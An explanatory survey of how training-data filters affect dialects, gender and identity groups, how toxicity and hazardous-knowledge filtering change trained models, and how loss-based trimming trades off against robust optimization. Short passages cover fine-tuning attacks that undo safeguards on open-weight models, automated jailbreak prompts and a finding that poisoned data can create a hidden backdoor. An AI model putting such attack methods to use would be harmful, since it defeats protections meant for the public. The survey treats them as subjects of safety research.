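Even rules that largely ignore wording can favour some people's pages. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, used that page to work out who ran the site, and tested ten filters on another page from each site. The rules written for DeepMind's Gopher model check length, repetition, symbols and the presence of common English words. They removed 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion but 19% from sites about law, and 42% of jewellery designers' pages but 16% of counsellors'. Removal rates varied less by region, from 26% for Northern Europe to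 31% for Eastern Asia. When Lucy and colleagues read pages from heavily filtered topics such as fashion, they found lists of product names and specifications that had probably accompanied pictures.

### African American Language in web text

The best-documented case of uneven filtering concerns African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many African Americans use. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version built without the blocklist. They labelled each page's dialect with a classifier trained on tweets and found that the blocklist had removed 42% of the pages labelled African American, 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned and 6.2% of those labelled White-aligned.

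Only 31% of the removed pages were largely sexual, and others dealt with medicine, law or politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. In a small sample of these, Dodge and colleagues judged 22% of the pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive. Most of the sampled pages were offensive or sexual, so the blocklist often removed such pages correctly.

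In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) applied a dialect classifier to 12 public corpora. The share of documents it labelled African American Language ranged from 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only highly educational pages, to 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, which applies little filtering. The corpora draw on different sources, so filtering may not explain the whole range. But FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb, where the share was 0.03%, about thirty times as high.

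Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality on equal numbers of RedPajama-v2 pages in African American Language and in mainstream English. Thirteen of the 16 favoured mainstream English. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their reference corpus, which is surprising because Wikipedia is written in mainstream English.

The dialect labels are unreliable, however. Three annotators, all native speakers of African American Language, read 1,054 texts from C4 that the classifier had labelled as their dialect. They found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the texts that the classifier gave a probability of 50% to 60%, but in only 23.0% of those it gave more than 90%. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne.

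If the count includes false alarms, the true shares in the corpora would be even smaller than measured, unless the classifier also misses many real examples. These errors cast more doubt on the comparison of filters. Deas and colleagues based it on pages to which the classifier gave a probability of at least 80%, the range in which the annotators had confirmed the fewest texts. If RedPajama-v2 resembles C4 in this respect, some of the 13 filters may simply have ranked lists of search terms below ordinary prose, as a quality filter should. The same errors could explain the Wikipedia exceptions, because Wikipedia has many articles about rappers. The 42% removal rate that Dodge and colleagues reported also depends on this classifier.

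A second test used texts from sources chosen in advance: transcripts of recorded conversations, hip hop lyrics and tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters favoured the transcripts, which come closest to everyday speech. Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the choice of filter, since such transcripts are rare on the web.

### Mentions of women, men and transgender people

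A filter can also remove text about a group, whoever wrote it. Stranisci and Hardmeier sampled Common Crawl pages from August 2024 and looked up the people named in them in Wikidata, a public database that records gender and country of birth. They found about 128,000 mentions in each sample and applied seven filters. They reported results separately for people of Western and post-colonial origin. Combining the two gives these figures:

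| Filter | Men's mentions removed | Women's mentions removed | Women's share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 21.5% |
| Blocklist of mostly sexual words (used for C4) | 2.2% | 4.0% | 21.2% |
| Blocklist of slurs (Hatebase) | 0.4% | 0.6% | 21.4% |
| Toxicity classifier: Perspective | 0.1% | 0.1% | 21.5% |
| Toxicity classifier: profanity-check | 0.2% | 0.8% | 21.4% |
| Toxicity classifier: FastText | 0.3% | 0.9% | 21.4% |
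| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.4% | 12.4% | 22.1% |
| Similarity to OpenWebText (pages popular on Reddit) | 44.3% | 33.2% | 24.7% |

The C4 blocklist removed mentions of women almost twice as often as mentions of men, but the reference-corpus filters removed mentions of men more often. These filters also discarded far more text, so they changed the gender balance more. Filtering by similarity to OpenWebText raised women's share of mentions by about three percentage points, while the C4 blocklist lowered it by 0.3 points.

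Pornography partly explains how the blocklists and toxicity classifiers affect mentions of women. Among the Western women whose mentions they removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not in the top five before filtering. Removing some of those sentences may do no harm. The study covers only people with a Wikidata entry, so it cannot show how filtering affects text about people who are not well known.

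Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, extended the work to transgender people and to world regions, using four filters. The C4 blocklist flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender (non-transgender) people. The slur list flagged a smaller share of sentences mentioning transgender people (3.5%) than cisgender people (5.7%), and the two classifiers showed little difference between the groups.

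These percentages are much higher than the chance that a filter will flag an ordinary sentence about a transgender person. The researchers calculated them only on 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, and this restriction can by itself create a difference between groups. Suppose a blocklist flags 30 of 1,000 sentences about group A and 30 of 1,000 about group B. If the other filters flag 30 more sentences about A but only 10 more about B, the blocklist's rate among flagged sentences is 50% for A and 75% for B, even though it flagged both groups equally often. The published rates also fit poorly with the description of the sample. For mentions of men, the four filters' rates add up to 77%, but they should total at least 100% if each sentence was flagged by at least one filter.

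The way the researchers chose the sentences also helps explain the most extreme result, which is that the C4 blocklist flagged 99.3% of the sentences that mentioned Central America or its people. The slur list flagged 0.2% of them, and the two classifiers flagged 8.1% and 0.4%. If the sample contains only sentences flagged by at least one of these four filters, the other three can account for at most 8.7%, so the blocklist must have flagged at least 91.3%.

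The paper doesn't explain the Central American figures, but this pattern suggests sexual vocabulary rather than ethnic slurs as the cause. Three guardrails, models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs, flagged between 66% and 99% of the same sentences. Many of these sentences may therefore come from pornography or sex advertisements that label people by nationality. Someone would have to read them to confirm this and to check whether most came from a few repetitive websites.

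Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences in the study and would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. For example, they would have kept a sentence, flagged by automated systems, about how audiences in the early 1970s received a Black woman singing about sex. But the 88.5% is a poor estimate of how often filters are wrong, because the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed. The students agreed with each other 85% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance. They also made opposite judgements about similar material, marking 41 sentences for removal because the text treated sex workers as commodities and 22 for keeping because removal would make sex workers less visible.

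### The case for filtering

Leaving the web unfiltered would not serve these groups well either. Deas and colleagues found that the C4 blocklist removed many texts that their annotators considered inappropriate or stereotyping. Even after filtering, the annotators judged that 28.9% of the African American Language texts were inappropriate for a model to generate and 24.5% reinforced stereotypes. Both figures are rough because the annotators agreed little about which texts were inappropriate and no more than chance about which were stereotyping.

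Much of the surviving text was also a poor record of how people speak. Annotators found features of the dialect in some C4 texts, but thought that 51% of those texts were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of these seemed machine-written, but some were social media posts in which companies imitated the dialect to sell things. Keeping more such text would increase the dialect's share of a corpus, but would train a model on a caricature of it.

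Existing filters are a clumsy way to remove such material. Writers get around blocklists with asterisks and misspellings, which appeared in many of the inappropriate texts left in C4. Reference-corpus filters are even less suitable because, in Stranisci and Hardmeier's test, they kept harmful sentences at a higher rate than sentences overall. Filtering by similarity to Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences but about 90% of those that a blocklist or toxicity classifier had flagged as harmful. Filtering by similarity to OpenWebText kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the flagged ones.

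A developer who wants to remove abuse needs a filter built for that purpose. The developer can test it on several dialects before using it, as the Dolma corpus's developers did with their toxicity classifier. Few developers publish enough for outsiders to repeat such a test. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that those for GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, among others, did not mention how the developers filtered harmful text.

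### Matching images to captions

Image datasets pair each picture with text from the web page, usually the alternative text that websites supply for people who cannot see the picture. This text is often uninformative or written to attract search engines. Developers therefore filter the pairs with CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts an image $I$ and a text $T$ into lists of numbers, $f(I)$ and $g(T)$. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

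$$s(I,T) = \frac{f(I) \cdot g(T)}{\lVert f(I) \rVert \, \lVert g(T) \rVert}$$

A picture and its caption are kept if their CLIP score exceeds a threshold, so quality here means that CLIP rates the two as a close match. *CLIP-CID* (2024) reports a threshold of 0.3 for LAION-400M, a dataset of 400 million such pairs. It also notes that pictures containing visible words often score highly even though they can be bad training data.

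Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, applied this filter to 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool, a public dataset, and kept the top-scoring 30%. In a random sample, 48% of the English captions passed, a higher share than for any other common language, as expected since CLIP learned from English captions. Pairs from websites with non-Western country domains tended to pass less often than those from Western ones. Captions containing words such as "gay", "lesbian" or "transgender" also passed less often than captions with other identity words. *FineVision* (2025) cites a finding by Pouget and colleagues (2024) that restricting training to English captions harms models' performance for underrepresented socioeconomic groups, though it raises scores on Western-centred benchmarks.

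Hong and colleagues used Amazon's face-analysis software to guess the gender and age of the people in about 11,000 pictures that each showed one face. The software classified 42.1% more pictures as male than as female before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards, so the female share fell from about 41% to 38%. Girls passed the filter more often than boys, but older women passed less often than older men.

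Hong and colleagues use the term "exclusion amplification" for cases where a filter removes more from groups that were already scarce. Their results for gender and language fit that description, but their results for race do not. Faces that CLIP associated with White people made up 67% of the pictures, yet they passed the filter less often than faces it associated with Latino or Black people. Only the Asian group had a lower pass rate than the White group.

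All these group labels are guesses based on appearance, and Hong and colleagues do not claim that a person's identity causes CLIP to give a lower score. Some groups may appear more often on websites with carefully written captions. The filter also does little to keep out harmful material. About a quarter of the pairs from websites categorized as pornographic, violent or extremist passed, compared with 30% of all pairs.

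### Choosing which duplicate to keep

Deduplication removes repeated items on the assumption that they are redundant. When copies are exact, it doesn't matter which one a developer keeps. But some methods also remove near-duplicates, such as one of two photographs of a doctor at a desk, which may show different people.

*FairDeDup* (Slyman, Lee and colleagues, 2024) examined one deduplication method, SemDeDup. It uses CLIP to convert each image into numbers, sorts the images into clusters, and treats images in the same cluster as duplicates if their similarity exceeds a threshold. From each set of duplicates, it keeps only the image farthest from the centre of the cluster. Slyman and colleagues used it to remove half of LAION-400M. A model trained on the remaining half had the right answer among its top five predictions for 89.7% of images in ImageNet, a standard test, compared with 89.9%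 for a model trained on the full dataset.

Their alternative, FairDeDup, changes only the choice of which image to keep. Developers write short descriptions of groups that they want to represent. Slyman and colleagues used 110, which combined age, gender, skin tone, race and ethnicity. Within each cluster, the algorithm tracks how closely the images kept so far match each description $P_j$ on average, written $\bar{s}_j$. From the next set of duplicates $D$, it keeps the image that best matches the description with the lowest average:

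$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x \in D} \; \mathrm{sim}(x, P_c), \qquad c = \arg\min_j \bar{s}_j$$

If the photographs kept from a cluster of hospital staff rarely resemble older women, for example, the algorithm will choose the duplicate that looks most like an older woman. To check the effect, Slyman and colleagues ran both methods on FACET, a smaller collection in which people had labelled each person's apparent gender, skin tone and age:

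| Share of people outside the majority category | By gender | By skin tone | By age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deduplication | 32.92% | 51.28% | 44.74% |
| After SemDeDup | 31.91% | 50.46% | 43.62% |
| After FairDeDup | 32.29% | 51.06% | 44.06% |

SemDeDup reduced these shares by about one percentage point. FairDeDup recovered almost three quarters of the loss for skin tone and just under two fifths for gender and age.

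Slyman and colleagues also trained a model on the half of LAION-400M that FairDeDup kept, and its ImageNet score was again 89.7%. They then tested how well each model recognized 52 categories of people, such as occupations, and measured the gap in true-positive rates between masculine- and feminine-looking people. The largest gap in any category was 30 points for the model trained on all the data, 35 with SemDeDup and 30 with FairDeDup. But the average gap between middle-aged and younger people was largest with FairDeDup, at 7.5 points, compared with 6.3 for the full data and 5.9 with SemDeDup.

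FairDeDup depends on CLIP to recognize the groups, so it inherits CLIP's errors. It also balances each cluster separately, so it can do little to correct an imbalance between male and female dancers if the clustering has put them in different clusters.

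## What filtering does to the trained language model

Developers usually remove abusive pages from a corpus so that the model will write less abuse. But those pages also teach the model what abuse looks like, so removing them can weaken other abilities. Testing this takes a lot of compute, because researchers have to train a new model for each version of the corpus.

### What toxicity filters take away

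In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 language models, each with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to compare ways of choosing training text. In the toxicity experiments, they scored each document with the Perspective classifier and removed those that scored above a threshold, which they varied from 0.95 down to 0.3. They then fine-tuned each model (trained it further) on individual tasks and compared it with a model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

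Heavier filtering made the models produce less toxic text, but it also made them worse at recognizing toxic text, which matters to companies that use language models to moderate comments. The models best at detecting toxicity were trained on data from a reverse filter, which removed the *least* toxic documents. Filtering out toxic documents also made question answering worse, even on subjects unrelated to toxicity. Removing the most toxic 5% of C4 lowered the average score by 0.7%, and removing 39% lowered it by 2.7%.

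Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that some of this loss may come from having less text. Removing the same number of documents at random would have separated the effect of having less text from the effect of which text was removed. Having less text can't fully explain the loss, though, because a quality filter that removed 27% of C4 raised the average score by 1.2%.

The quality filter also made models better at detecting toxic text and more likely to generate it. Books may be one reason, because the filter scores them highly and they contain more profanity and sexual content than other sources. But removing the highest-scoring documents also made the output more toxic, so books can't fully explain the result.

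### Training on 4chan

Before most people use a language model, developers train it further to be polite and helpful. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* whether toxic text in the original corpus makes this later correction easier. They trained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on C4 plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They kept the amount of C4 text constant so that no model lost clean data, and trained each version twice.

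The idea behind the experiment concerns how networks store concepts. A network turns text into lists of numbers called activations, and a concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations. Networks learn more concepts than this space has dimensions, so some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues measure the entanglement of concept $i$ by its largest overlap with any other concept, where each $v$ is a direction of length one:

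$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Suppose the directions for toxicity and medicine have an overlap of 0.8. Pushing the activations 10 units away from toxicity then also pushes them 8 units away from medicine, and the model may start to avoid medical topics. With an overlap of 0.2, the same push would move them only 2 units away from medicine.

A concept's frequency matters because ordinary training minimizes average loss. Confusing two common concepts raises the average noticeably, but confusing a rare concept with something else hardly changes it. Training therefore tends to keep common concepts apart and let rare ones overlap with others. Li and colleagues checked this with a tiny network that had to represent 12 sequences in four dimensions. When some sequences were rare in the training data, they were more entangled than the rest. As their share of the data grew, their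 entanglement fell towards the others' average of about 0.8.

The full-sized models showed a similar but modest effect. Li and colleagues tested how well a linear classifier could tell toxic from harmless text using the activations of each of a model's 384 attention heads, the small components that pass information between words. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the model trained on 25% 4chan text than in the model trained on none. More heads also reached high accuracy, which mattered more for what followed.

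They then tried to make the models less toxic, mainly through steering, which shifts the activations of 30 heads away from the toxicity direction as the model generates text. They also tried a polite instruction in the prompt, fine-tuning on example answers, and preference training, which shows a model pairs of answers and trains it to favour the better one. The prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen, whose toxic examples target 13 demographic groups. Perspective scored the toxicity of the output from 0 to 100. The last two columns give the models' loss on ordinary web text, where a higher number means more damage to general ability.

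| Treatment | ToxiGen: no 4chan | ToxiGen: 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts: no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts: 10% 4chan | Loss: no 4chan | Loss: 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Polite instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
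| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Fine-tuning on answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the model trained only on clean text when neither was treated, but less toxic with any of the treatments. The steered models were least toxic with 10% 4chan text. Their toxicity rose above that share but stayed below that of the steered clean-text model. The best share for the two kinds of further training was between 10% and 15%.

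The loss figures make the steering results less impressive. On ToxiGen, the 4chan model was clearly better even accounting for loss, since weak steering cut its toxicity to 16.3 at a loss of 2.65, whereas the clean-text model still scored 19.8 at a loss of 2.88. On RealToxicityPrompts, the two models had about the same toxicity at a loss of 2.85 to 2.88. Strong steering also damaged the 4chan model more, which is unexpected if its toxicity direction is better separated from everything else. That doesn't refute the explanation, because the same strength setting may shift activations further in one model than in the other. The preference-training result is stronger evidence that toxic data helped, because toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts was less than half as high at almost the same loss.

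Li and colleagues also attacked the models with automatically generated prompts designed to produce harmful answers. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 38.5% of 200 requests with the 4chan model and 46% with the clean-text model, a difference that could be due to chance.

A better-separated toxicity direction isn't necessarily fair. Li and colleagues listed the 50 vocabulary items closest to the direction in each model. In the clean-text model, the list included "Gay" and "rapper". In the model trained with 25% 4chan text, it included "stupid" and "worst", but also "Jew" and "Jews". Steering away from this direction might therefore discourage harmless text about Jewish people, and this effect wouldn't show up in a toxicity score.

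The experiment is too limited to show that every developer should add 4chan to the training data. The models were small, learned from at most 26 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and scored 31% to 33% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test on which guessing gets 25%. The experiment also covered only one attribute and one forum. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the best share by experiment. An unfiltered web corpus already contains some toxic text, so most developers mainly need to decide how much of it to keep. In Longpre and colleagues' version of C4, about 5% of documents scored above 0.9 on Perspective.

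### Removing hazardous knowledge

The evidence for filtering is much better when the target is technical knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological weapons. Their simplest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, or 8.4% of the main corpus. In the last stage of training, which uses more specialized text, a second version used a classifier to keep harmless documents that the blocklist had flagged.

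The filtered models did much worse on questions about hazardous biology, and on one form of the test they did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

They were mainly interested in models whose weights anyone can download, because a user can fine-tune such a model to undo its safeguards. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models still resisted fine-tuning after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly disabled one of the other safeguards but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

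O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not a lot for a determined attacker. They expect getting good data to be harder, since the collection they used for testing cost over $200,000 to make, including its test questions. The filtered models could also use hazardous information supplied in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. Adding a second safeguard helped with this, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. The multiple-choice questions they used measure factual knowledge, which is only part of what an attacker would need.

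Filtering had a weaker effect on a much larger model. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without these cuts and 33.3% for the older Kimi K3. Further training would have added 57 points without the cuts, which removed about a sixth of that gain.

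Moonshot's cuts differed from the biology filter in two ways. First, the Kimi launch post describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3, so the new model presumably kept whatever K3 had already learned about hacking. Second, Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot removed security material from two later stages of training but kept general coding tasks. Being very good at reading and fixing code provides much of the skill needed to break it.

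### Facts and manners of speaking

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the effect of filtering depends on whether the target is knowledge or a propensity (a tendency to behave in some way), which would explain why filtering works for biology but backfires for toxicity. A laboratory technique appears in few documents, and a model that wasn't trained on them can't easily infer the details. An insult requires no special knowledge, since a model trained on ordinary English has most of the words it needs and a few examples in a prompt can supply the tone.

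They tested this idea on models that Maini and colleagues (2025) had trained on text filtered for toxic and other harmful content. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered ones, and prompts containing a few examples of bad behaviour could still induce it. The distinction remains a hypothesis, since no experiment has filtered the same corpus for both kinds of material, though it fits the Moonshot result because hacking combines specific facts with general programming skill.

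If the hypothesis is right, a developer has good reason to remove hazardous technical documents but less reason to remove every rude one. The side effects also differ, because toxicity filters and blocklists can remove a larger share of some groups' writing than of others'. The developer may be able to make the model just as polite through later training instead.

A developer can also label toxic text instead of deleting it. Li and colleagues tested a method by Prabhumoye and colleagues (2023) that adds a note to each training text stating whether a classifier rated it toxic, then asks the trained model for non-toxic text. The model scored 19.0 on ToxiGen, compared with 41.4 for the untreated clean-text model (lower is better). On RealToxicityPrompts it scored 30.1, only slightly better than the untreated model's 31.2. Labelling keeps minority writers' text in the corpus, but if the classifier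 mistakes a dialect for abuse, the model will learn the same mistake.

Developers also can't judge a batch of data in isolation. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) found that poisoned data with little effect on its own can create a hidden backdoor once somebody adds clean, contrasting data.

### Do filtered models serve dialect speakers worse?

A model will probably handle a dialect badly if filters have removed most of the text written in it. Deas and colleagues found that African American Language, for example, is often underrepresented in public training corpora. The entanglement experiment suggests one way this could cause harm, since a network might fail to separate a dialect that is rare in its training data from something else, such as rudeness or carelessness. This is a conjecture, because Li and colleagues studied toxicity rather than dialect.

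Few studies seem to have tested directly how filtering affects a language model's performance across dialects. A direct test would train two models on corpora that differ only in the filter, then ask both the same questions in several dialects. Longpre and colleagues had suitable models, because they also tried the C4 blocklist, but they tested question answering and toxicity and did not compare dialects. The closest result comes from Pouget and colleagues, who found harm from training image models only on English captions.

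Deployed chatbots serve dialect speakers worse in at least some cases. In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) asked Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, questions in several varieties of English. It gave lower-quality answers to questions in minoritized dialects, and typing errors widened the gap. The paper mentions filtering as a possible contributor, but the audit can't test this because outsiders can't retrain Rufus on different data.

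Even with the right pair of models, the choice of test questions would matter. Some earlier audits paired tweets in African American English with versions that paid workers had rewritten in standard English. Harvey and colleagues found that in over 10% of pairs, the original contained more swear words than the rewrite. A toxicity filter is likely to change how a model responds to swearing, and in a test built on these pairs, that change could look like an effect on dialect.

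## High-loss examples: wrong labels or rare groups

Developers can filter out doubtful examples before training, or keep them and use a training procedure that weights each one. Many such procedures base the weights on the loss, which training computes anyway. But a high loss may mean that the label is wrong, or that the label is right and the model has not yet learned that kind of case. Methods for noisy data assume the label is wrong and reduce the example's influence, while methods for neglected groups assume it is right and increase that influence.

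### Two opposite training objectives

Trimmed-loss selection keeps only the examples that the model finds easiest. If a developer believes that a share $\tau$ of the $n$ examples is clean, training becomes

$$\min_{\theta} \; \min_{S:\,|S| = \lfloor \tau n \rfloor} \; \sum_{i \in S} L(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

The procedure trains a model for a while, ranks the examples by loss, trains on the $\tau n$ examples with the lowest loss, and repeats. With 1,000 examples and $\tau = 0.95$, the 50 examples with the highest loss have no influence on the model in that round. This works well if most labels are right and the wrong ones contradict a pattern the model has already learned.

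Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimizes the largest group loss instead of the average:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} L(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of examples in group $g$. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh et al., 2019) tested it on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs placed on new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so a model can do well by looking at the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. An ordinary model classified 97.3% of test pictures correctly, but only 60.0% in its worst group. On CelebA, where the task is to recognize blond hair in celebrity photographs, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%.

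Group DRO alone left worst-group accuracy on CelebA at 41.1%. A large network can memorize its whole training set, and once its loss is near zero for every group, there is no worst group left to improve. Sagawa and colleagues therefore stopped training early, before the network could fit every example. Worst-group accuracy then rose to 86.0% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, while average accuracy fell by a few points. With ordinary training, early stopping lowered worst-group accuracy to 6.7% on Waterbirds and 25.0% on CelebA, because a network that can't fit every example tends to get the rare ones wrong when trained this way.

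Group DRO requires a group label for every training example. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, found a way to do without these labels. Their version of DRO limits the loss of any group above a chosen minimum size, whoever its members are. In practice, they pick a threshold $\eta$ and minimize

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(\max\{L(\theta; x_i, y_i) - \eta,\; 0\}\big)^2$$

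Examples with a loss below $\eta$ have no influence on training, and above $\eta$ an example's influence grows with its loss. This method therefore trains on the high-loss examples that trimming discards.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested DRO on an autocomplete system by paying workers to retype tweets with its help, then used the workers' answers to simulate how the user population would change over time. For African American English tweets, DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share of users who would keep using the system from 70% to 85%. Both measures fell slightly for Standard American English tweets. The researchers warned that an attacker's high-loss examples can easily resemble a minority group, and left open whether an algorithm could be both fair to unknown groups and robust to bad data.

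### What happens to 1,000 examples

Suppose a training set has 900 majority and 100 minority examples, and 5% of the labels in each group are wrong, which is 45 in the majority and five in the minority. The model has learned the majority's pattern well but still gets 40 correctly labelled minority examples wrong. If these 40 examples and the 50 mislabelled ones all have similarly high losses, the high-loss pool contains 90 examples, 45 from each group.

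A developer who knows that 50 labels are wrong might discard 50 examples from the pool. Since the developer can't use the losses to tell wrong labels from correct minority examples, the choice is effectively random. On average, it removes 25 examples from each group, which is 25% of the minority but only 2.8% of the majority. This reduces the number of wrong labels from 50 to about 22, but also removes about 22 correct minority examples.

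A developer who gives the pool more weight has the opposite problem. Half of the extra weight goes to the minority, which makes up only a tenth of the data, so the method does favor the neglected group. But 50 of the pool's 90 examples are mislabeled, so 56% of the extra weight trains the model on wrong labels.

The balance between these harms depends on how common wrong labels are. The table repeats the calculation for other error rates, keeping the 40 difficult minority examples and discarding as many examples as there are wrong labels:

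| Wrong labels in each group | High-loss pool | Minority discarded by trimming | Majority discarded by trimming | Extra weight on wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 8% | 0.2% | 20% |
| 5% | 90 | 25% | 2.8% | 56% |
| 20% | 240 | 50% | 17% | 83% |

Giving high-loss examples more weight mostly helps the minority when few labels are wrong, but mostly amplifies errors when many are. Trimming removes a larger share of the minority's data than of the majority's in every row.

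### Trimming the COMPAS data

In *Sample Selection for Fair and Robust Training*, Roh, Lee and colleagues (2021) used the COMPAS recidivism data to demonstrate the problem with trimming. They divided the records into four sets by gender and whether the person reoffended, then tracked a simple model's loss on each. The smallest set had the highest loss throughout training, so trimming would discard most heavily from that set.

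They then flipped 10% of the training labels, choosing the flips that would damage accuracy most, and gave the trimming method the share of clean labels. Trimming raised accuracy from 50.3% to 53.6%, but it also widened the equalized-odds gap from 12.3 to 14.5 percentage points, measured as the largest difference between a group's rate and the overall rate. The demographic parity gap hardly changed at this noise level.

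The effect is small. Trimming widened the equalized-odds gap by about two points, which is about as much as the untrimmed model's gap varied between runs, and neither model did much better than random guessing. In other tests, trimming narrowed the gap. On an artificial dataset, the gap fell from 55.7 to 42.4 points and accuracy improved. On COMPAS, it fell from 66.8 to 57.3 points when Roh and colleagues flipped the labels of only one group. The wrong labels were probably causing much of the unfairness in that case, so discarding some of them helped. Roh and colleagues went on to design a selection rule that also limits each group's share of the selected examples.

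### Why rare examples are worth memorizing

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, showed why rare training examples can matter a great deal for predicting future cases, so discarding them can do harm. Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as different species of bird photographed from different angles. A few subpopulations are common, but a long tail of others is rare, and many of these appear only once in the training set.

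Feldman says that a learning algorithm $A$ memorizes the label of example $i$ in a dataset $S$ if the trained model $h$ gets that example right only because the example was in the training data:

$$\mathrm{mem}(A, S, i) = \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}[h(x_i) = y_i] \; - \Pr_{h \sim A(S \setminus i)}[h(x_i) = y_i]$$

A photograph of an unusual owl has a memorization score of 0.75 if models label it correctly 95% of the time when it is in the training set and 20% of the time when it isn't.

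Suppose the photograph is the only one of its kind among 1,000 examples. If its subpopulation makes up about one in 1,000 future cases, memorizing the label will probably help with all of them. But the subpopulation might make up only one in a million, and then memorizing the label gains almost nothing. One photograph isn't enough to tell which is true. Since memorizing a correct label does little harm, the best strategy is to memorize it in both cases.

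The gains add up because many subpopulations are rare. Feldman's numerical example has 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subpopulations, and the frequency of the $i$-th most common subpopulation is proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the training examples are the only ones from their subpopulation. An algorithm that doesn't fit them has an error rate about seven percentage points above the best possible. With ten equally common classes, the best possible error rate is about 15%.

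The argument also applies to wrong labels. If a mislabelled example has many correctly labelled neighbours, a model can infer the right answer from them, so memorizing the wrong label is unnecessary and possibly harmful. If an example has no close neighbours, its recorded label is the best evidence available, and a model should memorize it as long as it is more likely to be right than any other label. Discarding a suspect label is therefore much safer in a common subpopulation than in a rare one, but a method that trims by loss alone treats both cases the same way.

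*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorization also helps models combine rare features. But *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cautions that memorizing errors can make a model worse if the noise rate is high. It also says it is unclear how well the theoretical results apply to more typical datasets. Feldman's argument is strongest for large, varied collections of images or text with few wrong labels.

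### Extra weight on bad data

*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) tested how bad data affects DRO without group labels. On COMPAS, two versions of DRO were less accurate than ordinary training, both on average and for the worst group, and their accuracy fluctuated sharply during training. After the researchers removed the 1,000 training examples with the highest loss, in five rounds of 200, both versions became accurate and stable. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels hurt ordinary training only slightly but made DRO much worse again.

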